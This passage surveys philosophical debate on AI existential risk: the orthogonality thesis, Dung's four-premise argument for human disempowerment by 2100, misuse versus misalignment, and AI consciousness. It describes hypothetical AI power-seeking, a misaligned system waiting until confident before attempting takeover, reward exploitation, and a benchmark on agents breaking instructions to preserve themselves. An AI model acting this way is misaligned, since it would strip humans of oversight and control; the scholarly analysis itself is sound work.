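The AlphaGo+++ lists rest on reading the orthogonality thesis as a limit on what a system can think. One of the two philosophers confirmed this reading online, writing that on their interpretation the thesis rules out even considering whether a world with more pleasure is better. This is a misreading, because Bostrom's thesis is about which goals can go with high intelligence and puts no limit on beliefs.

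Häggström separates two senses of "accessible". In the weak sense, a thought is accessible if the system can consider whether it is true, and a superintelligence can do this for every thought on both lists. In the strong sense, the system must also be able to conclude that the thought is true. Greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in this sense, as with the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility is false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go and the number of wins stays the same. If the term means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the system can see that the claim is true and carry on, because it cares only about Go.

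Dung makes the same distinction central to his paper. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions, and even at writing ethics papers, without wanting to do what is right. Dung uses this distinction to answer a stronger objection from the philosopher Peter Railton. Citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, Railton suggests that the ability to respond to moral considerations may develop together with the rest of intelligence, so that removing one would damage the other. Dung replies that this links intelligence to moral ability but does not settle whether intelligence brings moral motivation. But if Railton means that learning to respond to moral considerations includes learning to be moved by them, Dung's reply doesn't fully meet the objection.

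The orthogonality thesis therefore fails only if moral knowledge motivates those who have it. Häggström says three things would have to be true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any agent that learns them must act on them (a strong form of internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He accepts that the standard argument fails if all three hold, unless the true morality requires human extinction. Bostrom had discussed such a case in 2014, in which only pleasure has value and a superintelligence should therefore turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, which would not be human brains.

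Häggström doubts that the Tall Order holds but can't rule it out. If its probability is t, and the probability of catastrophe without it is q, the overall probability of catastrophe is at least

(1 − t) × q

which is above zero unless t is 1 or q is 0. He therefore keeps the conclusion that there is a risk. By itself that is a weak result, but he doesn't rest his case on a tiny probability. His own estimate of existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is somewhere near 10%.

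Philosophers' opinions give a rough idea of how much t might matter. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. The share of philosophers who hold a view isn't the probability that it's true, and many internalists hold weaker versions that wouldn't help here. But even setting t at 27% would leave nearly three quarters of q.

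Dung also argues that even strong internalism offers no protection. Internalists usually explain amoralists, who discuss ethics expertly but feel no pull to act on it, by saying that they don't make genuine moral judgements, because a genuine judgement includes some motivation. This form of internalism only restricts what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, the internalist can conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

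### How much the argument for risk needs

In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon gave a more careful version of the argument: there is an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is both out of human control and able to have any goal. They asked whether one system could be both. The replies give good grounds for saying that it could, so the charge of equivocation fails. Most people who worry about AI think only that a superintelligence could escape control, not that it certainly would, and Müller and Cannon accepted online that the argument might not need the stronger claim. The argument also doesn't need superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity if it were superior only in some strategically important areas. Such a system would be close to the badly designed instrumental AI that Müller and Cannon already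 concede might be catastrophic.

But a prospect must be more than possible to be realistic. The orthogonality thesis is only that high intelligence and a bad goal can go together, which leaves open how often they will. Someone who accepts it can't hold that a superintelligence is bound to be good, but can still think engineers will probably manage to build a good one.

Dung offers some evidence from actual systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and it can become very good at maximising almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because that collected points. Dung admits that success at games may not carry over to the wide range of real tasks that a superintelligence could handle, which might be learnable only with certain kinds of reward. He also notes that systems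 trained in other ways may have no goals at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from values, because intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs and so always carries values with it. Even if that is true of AI, values that serve a system's own survival give little reason to think the system is safe.

The argument for existential risk also requires that a bad goal lead to disaster. Most versions rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that a capable system will seek power because power helps whatever the goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of that thesis and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. This objection doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means or on whether machines can reflect. Häggström's reply to Müller and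 Cannon doesn't answer it, because he takes instrumental convergence as given.

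## Research on AI risk and AI minds at Erlangen since 2022

Müller and Cannon had concluded that nobody had yet given a sound version of the standard case for existential risk. Dung, then a research fellow at PAIR, made a different case in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). He thought most warnings about AI appeared in blog posts and forums without explicit premises, so critics had no clear target. He concluded that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

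Disempowerment here means that humanity can no longer determine its own future. Dung compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human goals they can't influence. He thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, because an AI could use the resources people need and would have little reason to keep them alive.

### Dung's four premises

1. By 2100, humanity can build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
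2. If humanity can build such AI, it will.
3. If humanity builds such AI, at least some of it will be misaligned.
4. At least one of these misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity.

Dung adds that the attempt will succeed. This is nearly true by definition, because he calls a system "capable" of disempowering humanity only if an attempt by it would succeed.

Readers can put their own probability on each premise, given the ones before it, and multiply:

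P(disempowerment by 2100) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80% gets a product of about 41%, and someone who gives each 50% gets about 6%. The product is a lower bound because the same outcome could happen in other ways, such as someone releasing a hostile AI on purpose.

**Humanity can build it.** Dung relies on scaling, the steady improvement of language models with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He cites a projection by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow by about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. A developer able to train a powerful model could probably also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The premise is weakest in its strong sense of "capable", which requires that the AI would win a conflict with humanity. An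 AI that is better than people at research, hacking and persuasion would have a good chance of winning, but the premise requires more than a good chance.

Dung argues that humanity will build this kind of AI because companies want the profits and states want the military advantage. He also expects algorithms to leak and hardware to get cheaper, until many groups could build such a system and a reckless one does. He thinks a ban would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, which need large, visible projects and add little to economic growth. But a failed takeover attempt might frighten governments into stopping development. Dung replies that a clever system would wait until it was confident of success, though this doesn't rule out a weaker system trying too early.

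Some AI will be misaligned. Designers would have to specify everything people care about, then get the system to pursue it in situations unlike its training. Existing systems exploit badly specified rewards. Developers would have no second try with an AI that could take over, and every developer would have to succeed because a single failure would be enough for a takeover.

That last step fits badly with Dung's definition of "capable". To disempower humanity, a misaligned system would have to beat whatever aligned AI other people have, so each developer who succeeds makes another's failure less likely to be fatal. Dung considers using aligned AI as a defence but thinks it relatively unlikely to work, partly because the first developer to build such a system would have to be responsible. A defence spread across many developers might depend less on the first.

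**It will seek power.** Dung relies on instrumental convergence, and adds that a sufficiently capable AI could take control without sacrificing much of its final goal. The premise is weakest if AI minds are as messy as human ones, with many competing drives and no single goal to maximise. In 2024 Dung answered that reinforcement learning seems to give a system a clear final goal, namely its reward. A year later he and a co-author were more cautious. They discussed the rival view that reward shapes a system's habits without becoming its goal, and argued that even a system driven by habits might seek power. They called the argument from instrumental convergence credible, but thought that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. Dung has since worked on gathering such evidence. For example, his profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a benchmark that tests whether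 AI agents break human instructions in order to preserve themselves.

People could also lose control without any AI seeking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how AI could displace people from the economy, culture and government, and so weaken the mechanisms that keep these systems serving human interests. Rejecting Dung's fourth premise therefore does not rule out this slower loss of control.

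### Aligned AI and misuse

Dung's fellowship ended in 2024, and he moved to Ruhr University Bochum. His next paper on the subject was *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), written with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who is based in Erlangen. They ask what happens if developers do manage to align AGI, which they define as systems that are better than people at virtually every cognitive task.

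An aligned AGI does what its operators want, and they may want to rule everyone else. A misaligned AGI might take over by itself, but a would-be dictator could hardly use it, because it wouldn't reliably carry out a long plan. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this goes too far. Everyone outside the group whose goals the AI pursues is at risk, but if that group contains every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it. This leaves open how the AI should settle conflicts within the group, where one member may want to dominate the rest.

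They also point out that alignment comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to take over and still be a poor tool for a dictator. An AI that matches only its operators' present goals is harder to misuse over a long period than one that keeps following them when they change their minds, though it may drift into misalignment. A misaligned system also has less reason to seek power if its goal has an end point, such as having fun tonight, than if it aims to maximise pleasure everywhere.

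So there is no necessary tradeoff, but they think many current techniques create one in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the first. Constitutional AI replaces most of the human judges with an AI. Representation engineering directly alters a network's internal activity, for example to make the model more honest, but it can also make the model less honest.

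Companies use feedback training to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including someone who wants to poison people, and a small amount of further training can undo the training that made it harmless. The researchers who developed constitutional AI acknowledged that the method could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

How much damage someone can do depends on their access. Any user can try prompts that might get around a model's safeguards. Retraining a model takes more access, and editing its internal activity requires the model itself, which only its designers have unless the company publishes it or someone steals it. The designers are the hardest to guard against because a government could force them to retrain the system for its own purposes.

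The evidence of catastrophic misuse was mixed when they wrote. Two 2024 studies found that access to a language model made no significant difference to plans for a biological attack compared with internet access alone. Companies' own 2025 reports gave some evidence that newer models do help.

An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse could refuse harmful orders. But customers want an assistant that does as they ask, and many safety researchers want a system that people can correct. People who can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

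The argument mostly compares an aligned model with one that has had no alignment training, which would be of little use to anyone. But developers' models are already helpful, so getting them to refuse dangerous requests more reliably would probably reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile. Their argument is most convincing for techniques that give whoever holds the model finer control over it. They admit that they examined only a few techniques, and they don't recommend giving up on alignment.

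They want governments to adopt measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. Their main candidate is slowing the race between companies and between states. In a separate paper listed on PhilPeople, they argue against the view that racing to AGI serves a powerful country's own interests. They also suggest independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and checks on who is buying access.

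Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a harder case. It helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely, but it also gives malicious people a model whose safeguards they can remove. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want companies to disclose how they balance their own interests against those of users and everyone else. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it. Most of these measures would reduce the risk of misuse more than the risk of a sudden takeover, since by assumption society couldn't restrain a hostile AGI once it was loose.

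### Alignment without control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which Müller revised in 2026, describes a common hope about superintelligence. On this view, people probably couldn't control such a system once it was running, but they wouldn't need to if developers gave it the right values at the design stage and those values stayed stable.

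In *No value alignment without control*, a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Björn Lundgren argues that value alignment requires control. He addressed the topic in October 2023 in a talk at Utrecht University's Ethics Institute called *Can Value Alignment Solve the Control Problem for AI?*. By 2026 he was a senior research fellow at PAIR.

If he is right, misuse is harder to avoid, because whoever keeps control of an AI can also abuse it. People who hold the common hope could accept that developers need control during training but deny that anyone needs it forever.

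### AI suffering and consciousness

People might also harm AI systems, as Müller had noted in 2014. Dung addressed this in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, a 2023 paper listed among PAIR's publications, and again in his book *Saving Artificial Minds* (2025), where he argues that AI suffering is a serious near-term concern. People now treat AI systems as mere objects, but they may soon build some that can suffer, and the wellbeing of those systems would then matter in its own right. The scale could be enormous because AI systems are easy to copy, which would multiply any suffering just as it would make a hostile AI dangerous.

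All this depends on whether a machine could be conscious. Biological naturalists think consciousness depends on features of living things, which would rule out a conscious computer of the usual kind. Christian de Weerd, another philosopher on PAIR's list, disagrees. In *What matters is not what lies dormant beneath* (2026), he argues that AI consciousness is not about biological substrates, the material a mind is made of. If he is right, knowing that a chatbot runs on silicon doesn't settle whether it feels anything.

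Dung reaches a similar view in a commentary on the neuroscientist Anil Seth, according to a summary on PhilPeople. He thinks Seth's arguments make biological naturalism worth taking seriously, but no more plausible than the view that AI can be conscious. He adds that someone can reject biological naturalism without holding that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

He also makes a positive argument that people should believe what an ideal science would conclude, and he thinks such a science would attribute consciousness to some possible AI systems, including ones that run on conventional chips. But a biological naturalist will predict a different conclusion, and nobody can carry out the ideal science to see who is right.

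The practical proposals vary in how cautious they are. Müller's encyclopedia entry mentions calls for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of artificial systems that have experiences. Dung and his colleagues have tried to measure the welfare of existing language models. They compared the models' stated preferences with their choices when navigating a virtual environment or picking a conversation topic, and they varied the costs and rewards. Agreement between a model's stated preferences and its choices is evidence that the preferences are stable. It doesn't establish whether the model feels anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a trend towards the view that only beings that can feel have moral status.

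### Müller's position in 2026

Some writers want AI ethics to concentrate on present harms, and others on distant catastrophes. Müller (2025), in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?*, a chapter in a collection dated 2026, calls this a false dilemma, because any rational agent considers both. Favouring one would make sense only in a very unusual situation, which he calls an "ethical singularity". He finds only one serious argument that people are in such a situation, and it has two premises:

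- The long term involves an ethically "significantly different" situation.
- This difference demands a version of "ethical fanaticism".

Fanaticism is the view that a vast benefit, however improbable, outweighs a moderate one that is fairly certain. Müller thinks there is little reason to accept either premise. He recommends returning to the normal balance of expected utility and working on problems in every period at once.

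A longtermist, who thinks that effects on the far future matter most, could answer that extinction is significantly different because no later generation can repair it. They could also deny that they need fanaticism, since a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. In Müller's own survey with Bostrom, the average estimate of the danger from HLMI was far higher than 1%, and the typical respondent expected HLMI within decades.

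Expected utility may also lead back to fanaticism. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10<sup>20</sup> future lives. In expectation it saves 10<sup>11</sup>, more than ten times the number of people alive today. Müller can avoid this result by putting an upper limit on utility or by ignoring very small probabilities, which is called the de minimis principle. Lundgren has written about that principle with H. Orri Stefánsson. Müller's position is easier to defend if he means only that both kinds of problem deserve work, because the thousandth researcher on one problem usually adds less than the first on another.

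He also resists treating AI ethics as only the management of risk. He made this case in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the first version of the encyclopedia entry, written when he was at Eindhoven, Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute (Müller 2020). He complained that press coverage concentrated on risk, security and predicted effects, as though everyone already knew what would be most ethical. In his view, a problem belongs to ethics only if people don't readily know the right thing to do. The question of whether it is ever permissible to kill with AI meets this test, but the possibility that AI might kill people does not by itself.

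The revised entry also discusses matters that a figure for expected harm leaves out, such as who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides. Some risks are to people's rights, which the European Union's AI Act covers alongside harmful consequences. Too much caution has drawbacks as well. AI also challenges humanity's view of itself as the intelligent and dominant species, and Müller wants philosophers to help develop a positive vision of a society with AI.

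Müller's treatment of superintelligence has changed since 2020. In 2020 it was the last of his ten main themes, covered in section 2.10 under the heading "singularity". The section included the speculation that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves by inventing AI, which would help explain why nobody has found signs of life elsewhere. Near the end, Müller quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who joked that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

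The 2026 entry covers the subject in section 2.8, "Superintelligence & Existential Risk", and omits both the speculation and the joke. Müller still finds religious undertones in some of the discussion, such as the promise of immortality, but he now describes the subject as mainstream and notes that avoiding existential risk has become a common theme at major AI companies. He thinks computing power has grown faster than Kurzweil predicted. Elsewhere, he observes that most predictions of AI's impact over the previous five years were too low. He also cites Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung for the claim that misuse as well as misalignment could create an existential risk.

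He mentions his argument with Cannon in one half of a sentence and cites Dung's defence of orthogonality in the other, without saying who is right. An encyclopedia author is supposed to be neutral, so this doesn't mean he has changed his mind. He is more direct at the end of the section, where he writes that even philosophers with compelling reasons to reject the arguments for existential risk should admit they might be wrong. He therefore thinks the discussion can be "justified and fruitful" even for someone who thinks the probability is very low.

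In a passage on agency, Müller is tempted to say that current AI has no "real values", only preferences, because it can't reflect on its values or change them. In the terms he used with Cannon, today's systems would then have only instrumental intelligence, which neither of them thought was harmless.
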